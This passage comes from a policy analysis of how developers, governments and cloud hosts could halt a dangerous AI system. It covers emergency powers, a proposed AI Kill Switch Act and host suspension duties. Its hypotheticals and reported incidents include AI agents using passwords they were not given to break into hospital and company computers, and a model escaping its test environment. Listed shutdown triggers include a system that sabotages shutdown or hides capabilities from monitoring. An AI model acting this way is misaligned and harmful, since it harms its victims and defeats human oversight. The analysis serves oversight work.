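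These answers could change within hours, during which the agents would still hold the passwords. If the broker discovered that someone had altered its customs records, the developer might reassess the risk under Measure 4.2, but the Californian test would probably still not be met because nobody had been injured. If one of the outside firms were a hospital and its equipment began to malfunction, a Korean agency could request a shutdown.

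### Reading the others' silence

Each of these parties can be right that its own trigger has not been met and still be wrong to feel reassured by the others' silence. When the developer announces nothing, the cloud host infers that the model is below the developer's threshold. It probably is, but the threshold is based on what a model can do, and the host wants to know what this one is doing. The developer hears nothing from regulators, who have received no report because nobody has been hurt. As in the smoke-filled room, each party is reassured by the others' inaction, but these organisations are checking for different things.

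The evidence is also split among parties that may not recognise it or have a duty to act on it. Each customer sees one strange login and may put it down to a careless employee. The outside firms see somebody signing in with a valid password. If all three customers complain to the cloud host, the host may be the first to notice a pattern, but it doesn't have to act. The developer knows most about whether the three incidents could have a common cause, but may not see what customers do through the marketplace. The recruitment agency may have a duty to act, but it sees only about a third of the evidence.

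OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This would give every party in the example a duty, but it would not by itself bring the three complaints together, as a trigger based on shared information could. For example, every customer could be required to tell the developer within hours about any login its agent was not supposed to have, and a second such report could oblige the developer to restrict the model's use of outside accounts until it had found the cause.

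### Should the thresholds be left to judgement?

Anthropic has tried stricter thresholds and moved away from them. The first version of its policy, in 2023, called for stronger safeguards once models reached a set level of ability to copy themselves and adapt. A year later it concluded that this level did not warrant them. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because these could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying that its thresholds turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. A badly chosen threshold can halt a useful model for no benefit, and people who have seen this happen may ignore the next warning.

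The obvious objection is that the companies making these judgements lose money if they stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that footballers do not call their own fouls, and that stock exchanges suspend trading at a preset price level so that nobody has to decide in a panic. They want each company to name publicly what triggers a stop, who decides, and whether the decision would hold if competitors carried on. Anthropic does answer the last question in its policy, but its main promise to delay would not hold if competitors carried on.

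A company that decides whether its own threshold has been met can also change the threshold. On 8 July, a week before the date at which METR thought a crossing plausible, Anthropic clarified that its research threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it down by as much. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. Neither company necessarily wanted an easier rule, since new evidence is a good reason to revise one, but outsiders have little way of telling. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, AI Lab Watch objected that the framework generally didn't say how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, which made it "not much of a commitment" in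 substance.

The comparison with stock exchanges works better for some triggers than for others. Anyone can read a share price, but there is no equally good number for how dangerous a model is. Events are more like prices because an agent either has or hasn't used a password it was not given, and a company can fix its response in advance without solving the science of testing. Capabilities and forecasts will need judgement for some time, so it is more important that somebody outside the company can contest that judgement. METR could see confidential data and publish its disagreement, but it had no power to change Anthropic's decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

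Another option is to make halting the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, nobody has to prove danger to stop a run, and if everyone waits for someone else to produce the documentation, the run does not continue. OpenAI still treats a full safety case, the kind of rigorous argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

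## Can governments order a halt under emergency powers?

Unlike an outside reviewer such as METR, a government may be able to overrule a developer, even where no AI law gives it the power, because most governments have older laws for war, trade and disasters. Legislators wrote these laws with other dangers in mind, so officials who want to halt a model have to find one that applies.

A hypothetical case helps to show where emergency powers are a poor fit. An American developer's agents, running in a rented data centre in Virginia, start breaking into the computers of American hospitals. The developer thinks the reports of break-ins are mistaken and leaves the agents running. Federal officials believe the reports and want the agents stopped that night.

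### Export controls and the June directive

The order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control. The main American export control law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department restrict the supply of sensitive goods, software and technology for national security or foreign policy reasons. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department can also restrict a single company by letter, so an order can take effect within hours, as the June order did.

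The department may not have relied on that Act. The directive has not been published, and Perez notes that its legal basis is unstated. Most of what outsiders know about the text comes from Anthropic, which wrote that the government had cited national-security authorities and suspended all access by foreign nationals, including those employed by the company.

Anthropic would have had to know its users' nationality, not just their location, to avoid withdrawing the models worldwide, since a French engineer in Boston is still a foreign national. If it had verified every customer's nationality, it could have obeyed the directive and left Fable 5 running for all Americans, including any who wanted to use the jailbreak to write malicious code. The directive therefore caused a complete halt only because Anthropic lacked these records. A developer that has them could comply with the next such order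 and keep its model running.

Using a hosted model also may not count as an export, since the weights stay on the server. In opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department treated the sale of computing capacity over a network as a service rather than an export. It has since become more interested in remote use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

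A company has few good options for fighting an export control. It can appeal within the department, but the 2018 Act excludes the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. The company can still argue in court that the order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers. Anthropic's dispute ended in a settlement negotiated through private letters. Maldonado complains in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government.

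Export controls would do little to protect the hospitals, because the developer, the data centre and the victims are all American. Barring foreign customers would stop the agents only if foreign customers were running them.

### Four other American powers

The president has three more statutes to choose from, and anyone with a suitable legal claim can ask a court for an injunction.

| Power | Test | Who signs | Whom it can bind | Speed | Challenge |
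|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and a transaction involving a foreign interest | The president, who usually delegates the details to a department | Anyone under US jurisdiction, including developers and cloud hosts | Potentially hours | Federal court; Congress can also end the emergency by law |
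| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president considers the order necessary or appropriate for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | The president or a department acting for him | Companies that supply goods or services, including developers and cloud hosts | Potentially hours, if the department has rules ready | Federal court |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | For cable networks, a proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States; for radio, another national emergency is enough | The president | Network operators, and arguably data centres | Potentially hours | Federal court; owners can claim compensation |
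| Preliminary injunction or temporary restraining order | The applicant will probably win and suffer irreparable harm without the order; the judge also weighs hardship and the public interest | A federal judge | The defendant, and those acting with it who know of the order | Hours or days for a temporary order | A request to lift the order, or an appeal |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be the obvious choice if a foreign government were behind the attack on the hospitals. It would be harder to use against an American developer's malfunctioning agents, because the threat has to come substantially from abroad. The Act also bars the president from using it to block trade in "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges halted restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason, and a developer would surely argue that its model's answers are informational materials too. The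 Act does reach cloud hosts. A 2021 executive order based on it told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would let the department make American hosts refuse or restrict certain foreign customers' accounts.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to get goods produced. It lets the president allocate services and facilities and require companies to put government orders ahead of other work. Officials could perhaps claim the Virginia servers for another purpose, displacing the agents, but it is much less clear that they could order the servers left idle. The Act would at least reassure a host worried about being sued, because it protects companies that comply from damages claims by customers whose orders they fail to fill. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically.

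Section 706 of the Communications Act is the least suitable emergency power for halting an AI system. The president would have to proclaim a state or threat of war before closing a cable network, and closing it would cut off hospitals as well as AI agents.

An injunction suits the hospital case better than any of these. A judge can grant a temporary order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Microsoft used this procedure in 2010 against criminals who controlled a large network of hijacked computers. A federal court in Virginia ordered the company that ran the .com registry to cut off 277 domain names without warning the criminals.

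Microsoft could tell the judge exactly what to disconnect without knowing the criminals' names. A hospital that sees only an intruder may be unable to identify what to disconnect, just as Hugging Face could not trace its attackers to OpenAI. The hospital also needs a legal claim. The main American hacking statute covers intentional access, and the developer could argue that it never intended its agents to break in. Even if the claim is valid, someone must file it before a judge can act.

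### What the June executive order assigned

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed ten days before the directive, divides up some of the government's work on frontier AI. Mollenkamp, in CQ Roll Call, describes voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But it does not name anyone who may order a halt, and Perez adds that it expressly does not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

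Officials can still ask a company to stop. In June, OpenAI objected but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, based on voluntary agreements with a federal testing institute. Such a request can work when a company wants good relations with the government and has not yet launched its product. It may not work on the developer in Virginia, who already believes the government is wrong.

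### Britain and its missing switch

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would suit a domestic emergency better than the American statutes do. It allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, energy or communications. The monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if that would take too long. The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can, so they could bind a developer, a data centre or a network operator in the United Kingdom.

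The emergency regulations last 30 days at most, and lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can then make new ones. The regulations must be proportionate, and courts can strike them down. Ministers must also be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing laws might be too slow or too weak. Ministers used other laws even for the Covid-19 pandemic, which suggests they would hesitate to use these powers for a misbehaving agent.

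The Export Control Act 2002 is narrower. It lets the business secretary control transfers of sensitive technology, mainly through licences, and a company can challenge a decision by judicial review. According to an article on Mondaq, the Act doesn't mention AI, but its controls on technology with both civilian and military uses could cover it. These controls would not directly stop a British company from using a British model at home, though they could cause problems if some of its staff worked abroad.

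That gap led an MP to propose an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Mondaq describes it, the amendment would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was both compromised and likely to harm human life or cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. Lord Clement-Jones, who has taken up the cause in the House of Lords, said that the security services and regulators have "no specific agile statutory mechanism" to compel a shutdown. He is right about those bodies, because the emergency powers in the 2004 Act are general and belong to ministers.

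The British government rejected the calls for an off switch. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, which draws on BBC reporting, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that it "cannot simply turn AI off", because someone could develop and host the same model elsewhere if Britain blocked access or shut down infrastructure. The Cabinet Office also holds developers responsible for building in safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a switch in one country would offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

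This argument is a good reason not to rely on British shutdown powers to keep a dangerous technology out of the world, but a poor reason to leave a particular system running while it attacks a British hospital. If the agents run in a data centre in Slough, shutting down their servers ends at least the part of the attack run from there. If they run in Virginia, the British government can cut some of their connections but has to ask the US government or the developer to stop them.

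### An EU country acting alone

EU countries also have powers outside the AI Act. In March 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The order was based on the EU's general data-protection law, so it depended on whether OpenAI was using personal data unlawfully, not on whether ChatGPT was dangerous. Italy's authority could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters then. When a company has one, the authority in that country normally leads, and other countries' authorities can act alone only in urgent cases, for up to three months.

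France took a more drastic measure in May 2024, when its prime minister had TikTok blocked in New Caledonia during riots there. France's highest administrative court annulled the decision in 2025. It accepted that exceptional circumstances can justify cutting off a service, but only for as long as officials need to arrange something less severe. A government could try the same argument to block an AI model, but it would be ordering network operators to block access within its territory, and the model would keep running elsewhere.

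### Bills that would name a decision-maker

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), now before the U.S. Congress, would give the Homeland Security Secretary a power designed for hosted models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July as H.R. 9917. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies only to companies that run such a system or a product incorporating one, offer the technology to others over a network, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

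In an interview for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith lawyer Nikki Bhargava reads this as covering the developers of the largest models and the first companies to build on them, not ordinary business users. A cloud company that runs and sells a model could be covered if it earns enough from the model, but one that only rents out servers probably would not be. The department would have to update the definitions every year, so who is covered could change.

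The Secretary could order a company to stop a model from producing answers, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, cut off all users or shut the system down. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and officials would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then have to check. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

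Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from monitoring.
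- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A forecast of disaster is not enough, although three of the four kinds require no injury. The hospital break-ins have killed nobody yet, so the Secretary would probably rely on the fourth kind. The developer's lawyers could reply that an agent that steals a password to finish its assigned task is pursuing the right goal by a bad method.

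The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the power would reach one that began in an internal test. One answer is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. A harder problem is that the bill covers technology that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible.

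The bill also would not require the Secretary to act, and it sets no deadline for deciding on an order. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In late November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, when it would otherwise lapse.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software. The bill would help if a developer wanted to stop a model and lacked the means,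 but the developer in Virginia has the means.

California is further from having its own power to order a halt. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that requires experts to discuss possible safety rules, including a kill switch. The panel planned to meet in November, according to KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*. Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told the station that nobody knows what a kill switch would technically mean for a model spread over many data centres. This is a fair objection to requiring a single button, but a weaker one to requiring developers to be able to shut down every service they run.

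### Many powers and no lead agency

Overlapping powers probably make a halt more likely when political leaders want one, because a determined White House can usually find a law to try among the many available. The Commerce Department issued its June order about a day after Amazon's warning, although no law had made any official responsible for halting AI.

Overlapping powers are less helpful when the first warning reaches a junior official. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be the first to hear from the hospitals, but it can issue emergency directives only to civilian federal agencies. It would have to persuade the Commerce Department to stretch export law, or government lawyers to find a claim to take to court. Each office could reasonably think that another had the better law. A last-resort power also becomes harder to use as other powers are added, because a British minister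 has to show that existing laws might not be enough. The officials in Flint got stuck on a similar judgement. None of this measures how overlap affects AI halts.

Congress could make the overlap worse. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If that bill and H.R. 9917 both passed, two secretaries could each wait for the other to act. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that a third bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. That department would be the obvious one to handle AI, but the bill would also ban superintelligence permanently and has little chance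 of passing. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

People who accept that one official should have the power to order a halt may still object to how that official would use it. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government presented its evidence verbally, and hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain lost a tool they were using. Maldonado wants written notice, a chance to respond and fix the fault, set deadlines and an appeal. Unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe, she would have officials tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence and escalate only if the repair failed. She would also require the government to show that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the same capability. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe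 deployments, but under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

These rules are sensible for a jailbreak that somebody might exploit next month, but they work badly when agents are already inside a hospital's computers. The danger to the hospital is no smaller because another company's model could have done the same. American law has long let officials act first in such conflicts and hold a hearing promptly afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let federal inspectors close a surface mine at once if it posed an imminent danger. Mine operators could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days.

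H.R. 9917 takes a similar approach. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If the Secretary didn't answer the request to reconsider, silence would count as a refusal, so a company could lose its main product for a week without anyone having to explain why its evidence was wrong.

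## Should cloud hosts have a duty to halt dangerous workloads?

The agents that broke into the American hospitals were running in a rented data centre. Its owner could stop them that night without a statute or court order, because cloud hosts' contracts let them suspend customers. But hosts have no general duty to halt dangerous workloads, and H.R. 9917 would probably not create one.

A duty on hosts would matter most when nobody else is willing or able to halt a model. The Virginia developer refuses to halt its model because it thinks the reports are mistaken. If thieves ran stolen weights on rented servers, the developer would want to stop them but wouldn't control the machines. And if a customer runs an open-weight model in a rented account and won't stop it, the host is the next party that could halt it.

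### What the contracts allow

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026. The table compares that agreement with Microsoft's terms for online services from August 2026 and Google Cloud's terms as they appeared online in April.

| Host | Ground that could cover the hospital break-ins | Notice the host owes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Use that poses a security risk to any third party | None in advance; the suspension can start as soon as Amazon gives notice |
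| Microsoft | An attempt to gain unauthorised access to a device, account or network | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must suspend at once |
| Google | A violation of its acceptable-use policy | 24 hours to correct the violation, but another clause allows immediate suspension |

Google may suspend a customer immediately for violating its acceptable-use policy, even though its terms give customers 24 hours to correct a violation. This is because violating the policy also breaches a list of restrictions, and Google may suspend a customer without notice period for breaching any of them.

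These are standard terms. Large customers often negotiate their own, so a leading AI developer's contract may give it more protection.

Under the standard terms, the hosts may suspend a customer but do not have to. In another agreement, Microsoft expressly declines any obligations regarding customers' data or how customers use its products. Amazon requires its customers to immediately suspend any of their own users they learn are breaking the rules. A developer serving a model from Amazon's machines must therefore cut off a user it knows to be abusive, but Amazon does not have to act against the developer.

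The contracts also limit the damages a host could owe for a mistaken suspension. Amazon and Google exclude claims for lost profits and cap most damages at what the customer paid for the service over the previous year. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore a weaker excuse for waiting than it first appears, though a year's fees from a large AI developer could still be enormous. The host would probably worry more about losing that developer's business.

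Amazon may also end a contract immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities". A request need not be a binding order, so an official could get a customer cut off without following the procedures that emergency statutes require.

### What a host can see

A host that sells access to a model, as Amazon does through Bedrock, handles the requests and the answers. Microsoft may run automated classifiers on its AI services to detect violations. Google uses similar tools and may log a customer's prompts to check whether a suspected violation is real.

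A host that only rents out servers knows much less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such companies can learn about their customers' work, partly through interviews with six of the companies. The table applies its findings to the Virginia servers.

| Information | Can a customer falsify it? | What it would show in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login addresses | Often | Which company rents the servers |
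| Number and type of processors, hours of use | Hardly ever | A large operation, probably AI |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, but the work would probably run more slowly | That the model is probably answering requests, not training |
| Code, data and prompts | The host does not usually inspect them | What the agents are trying to do |

The host can also see which internet addresses its machines contact, even if encryption hides the content. A connection to a hospital proves little by itself, because plenty of legitimate software connects to hospitals to book appointments or send bills. But if a hospital supplies the times of the break-ins and the addresses they came from, the host can check them against its records.

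Hosts don't know their customers' code and data partly because of their own policies. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation, whereas Amazon promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or obey the law. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, can add a technical barrier to such access. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work, such as which model they are running, without revealing the rest.

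The host also has only coarse control over what it shuts down. Heim and colleagues judged it "highly feasible" to cut off an account, but not to cut off a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. To stop the agents, the Virginia host might have to suspend everything the developer runs there.

### Four roles, and two attempts at legislation

Heim and colleagues proposed that hosts should help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. As securers, hosts would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would store information that lets investigators trace an incident to a customer. As verifiers, they would confirm who their customers are and check, for example, that a company claiming to train several small models is not training one very large one. As enforcers, they would restrict customers that break the rules. They could slow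 a suspicious workload while somebody investigates, or shut down a system that spreads like a computer worm.

The proposal covers only customers that use enormous amounts of computing, and it excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. It is most convincing where a host can check compliance against its own records, as with a requirement to report large training runs. Filing every report and obtaining every licence would not have kept the Virginia developer's agents out of the hospitals' computers.

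In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American hosts verify the identities of foreign customers and report those that trained certain powerful models. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification requirement came from a 2021 order on foreign customers' accounts, which Trump had signed, but the department had still not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend identification to the largest domestic customers too. That would help investigators trace stolen weights, but it would add nothing in Virginia, where the host already knows who its customer is.

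California came closer to regulating shutdowns when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Before training a model that needed more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down fully and promptly, and describe the conditions in which it would do so. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train such a model, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify the customer, ask about its plans, keep records and be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

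The bill did not specify when a host had to use that ability. It would have helped when a host wanted to stop a customer but lacked the means, which is rare because hosts can already suspend accounts. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither shutdown requirement.

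### Two deliberate suspensions and a mistake

In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. By its own count, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence since mid-November. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, Amazon concluded that Parler could not moderate its site effectively. It announced the suspension on 9 January and took Parler offline just over a day later. Parler sued, and on 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned in mid-February with another host.

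On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, with two Israeli news outlets, reported that the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. About seven weeks after the report, on 25 September, it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said it had relied on its own business records, such as financial accounts and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. According to the *Guardian*, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

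Amazon and Microsoft both acted on information from others, and neither had to read a customer's private files. Parler's posts were public, and journalists gave Microsoft a specific allegation to check. Both companies took weeks to act, although their contracts allowed a faster response, and they acted only after a public scandal. A host that nobody was criticising might have waited longer.

In May 2026, Google suspended a customer's account very quickly, but by mistake. The customer, Railway, runs other businesses' software and rents some of its servers from Google. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action by Google suspended the account, along with many others, without warning. Google restored access nineteen minutes after Railway's monitoring raised the first alarm, but the disks, machines and network each had to recover separately,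 and Railway's customers faced an outage of about eight hours.

The outage also spread to software on Railway's own machines and on Amazon's. Railway's network got its routes to that software from a program on Google's servers, and the stored copies of those routes soon expired. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google gave no public explanation for the suspension, and that one business customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

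Railway could call its account manager at Google. Smaller customers may have to use the ordinary appeals process, and Google promised on a 2024 help page to answer those appeals within two business days. Microsoft tells customers in its terms to design their systems so that an interruption does not endanger anyone. This is sensible, but a host with a duty to halt dangerous workloads cannot assume that every customer has done it.

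### Orders, notices and detection

A law could require a host to halt a workload when a regulator orders it, when a developer or victim notifies the host of a danger, or when the host should have detected the danger itself.

| Test | Regulator's order | Notice from a developer or victim | Host's own detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False halts | The regulator can be wrong, but can be made to justify itself | Rivals can send false notices | Frequent, because dangerous workloads are rare |
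| Customers' dependence | The order can exempt essential services | The host must judge the side effects quickly | An automatic halt may ignore them |
| Confidentiality | The host need not inspect anything | The host checks one account | The host monitors everybody |
| Relocation | The regulator can order every host in its country to refuse the customer | Each new host needs a new notice | Customers can move to a host abroad that does not look |
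| Host's commercial interest | The host has little discretion to favour a large customer | The host may demand more proof against a large customer | The host profits from not looking |

**A duty to obey orders** is the easiest to justify because the host does not have to decide what is dangerous and can tell the customer that it had no choice. EU law already requires online hosting services to remove terrorist content within an hour of receiving an order. For AI, an order to the host would be a useful fallback if the developer refused to act or could not be identified. But the duty has no effect until an official issues an order, and the host might take the lack of one to mean the workload is safe.

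**A duty to act on notice** would let a victim trigger a halt without first persuading an official. The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to illegal content. A hosting service loses its protection from liability for what users store if it knows of illegal content and fails to act quickly, though the Act does not strictly impose a duty to remove it. A notice counts as knowledge if it would let a careful host recognise the content as illegal without a detailed legal examination.

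A host can read a post that somebody complains about, but it usually cannot see what a computation is doing. The approach would therefore work for only some AI notices. A host can check the times and addresses in a hospital's log of computer break-ins. A developer can show that someone else's account is running its stolen weights only if the host is able and allowed to examine them. If a notice says that a model has become deceptive, the host has no way to verify it.

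The law would also have to specify what the host must do when the customer disputes a notice. The Virginia developer will tell the host that the hospitals are wrong. If the host's records match the hospital's log, the law could reasonably require a partial halt anyway. The host could block the servers' connections to the hospitals without affecting the developer's other work, and suspend the account only if the attacks continued by another route. A false notice would then interrupt only a few connections for a few hours, so the host could act on less evidence.

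Such a duty would also help victims that, like Hugging Face, cannot identify their attackers. A victim that can trace an attack to a cloud company's IP addresses can notify the company, which can match the addresses to a customer. This does not work if the attacker disguises the attack's route.

A duty on companies that rent out servers to detect danger unprompted is much harder to defend. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten types of AI model a workload used. They caution that the test data was tidier than data from a real data centre and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Recognising the type of model is also far easier than recognising its purpose.

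Suppose a host runs 10,000 large AI workloads a month, ten of them dangerous. A detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones but also flag about 500 harmless ones. Even at 99.9% accuracy, half the alarms would be false. If the law punished missed dangers but not needless halts, hosts would have good reason to suspend every flagged workload and let the customers appeal.

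The EU forbids its member states from imposing a general monitoring duty on hosting services, largely to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. Hosts still look for certain kinds of abuse. Google Cloud, for instance, warns customers about stolen credentials, malware, phishing and cryptocurrency mining. These often leave recognisable traces, but an AI agent using a valid password it was not given can look like an ordinary employee.

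A detection duty makes more sense for a host that sells access to a model, since it already screens the model's inputs and outputs. The law could require the host to restrict an account when its own classifiers and reviewers detect an agent breaking into computers. The host would also need to inform the developer, because the same model may be misbehaving on other clouds.

The objection that customers can move to another host is weaker against all three duties than the suspensions suggest. Parler found a new host in about five weeks, and stored recordings can move in days, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised processors close together, which few companies can supply at short notice. A model that is only answering requests needs fewer processors and can move more easily, especially if the customer already rents from two clouds. Even then, a halt that lasts until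 the agents restart elsewhere could give the hospitals time to change their passwords.

The host's commercial interest is harder to deal with. Parler was a small customer by Amazon's standards, and Microsoft kept its other business with Israel. Neither case shows that a host would suspend a leading AI developer, which may be its largest customer and a company it has invested in. A law could require the host to send the regulator every serious notice it receives, along with its response, within a day. If the host dismissed a well-supported notice about a valuable customer, the regulator would have the evidence it needed to order a halt.

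## Who decides on safety when a developer and its host are partners?

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company. Microsoft also rents computing power to OpenAI, sells OpenAI's models to its customers and builds them into its own products. Its 2024 annual report listed OpenAI as a competitor. Any host that suspends a developer loses rent. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI, it would also lose some of the value of its OpenAI shares and its cut of OpenAI's revenue, and some of its own products might stop working.

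These interests do not all favour leaving a model running. A shareholder loses money if a disaster ruins the company. A competitor might gain from a halt, so OpenAI would have some reason to distrust a halt that Microsoft proposed.

Partners can also share test results, so each should know more about a model than a host that only rents out computing power would. But each may treat the other's review as sufficient. The developer may expect its partner to test the finished product, while the partner assumes the developer has already tested the model inside it. Sagan similarly worried about guards who rely on one another to stay alert.

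### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models in 2021, according to a paper Microsoft wrote for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably meant its use in another product. Staff documented for the board how both companies had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product, because a product can have safeguards that the underlying model lacks.

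Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. The company did not say what the board found, whether it changed anything, who its members were, what the thresholds were, or what would happen if the two companies disagreed. The process it described took place before release, and Microsoft did not mention any power to withdraw a model afterwards.

### The test in India

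In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told the *New York Times* he had heard that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval (Roose, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. By Kokotajlo's account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

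Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021, so it is unclear what this predecessor was. After the article appeared, Shaw reversed the denial, saying that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing ran a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

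Microsoft thus confirmed the test and the missing review. The statements Roose quotes do not address the allegation that the board let the wider release go ahead after hearing about the strange behaviour.

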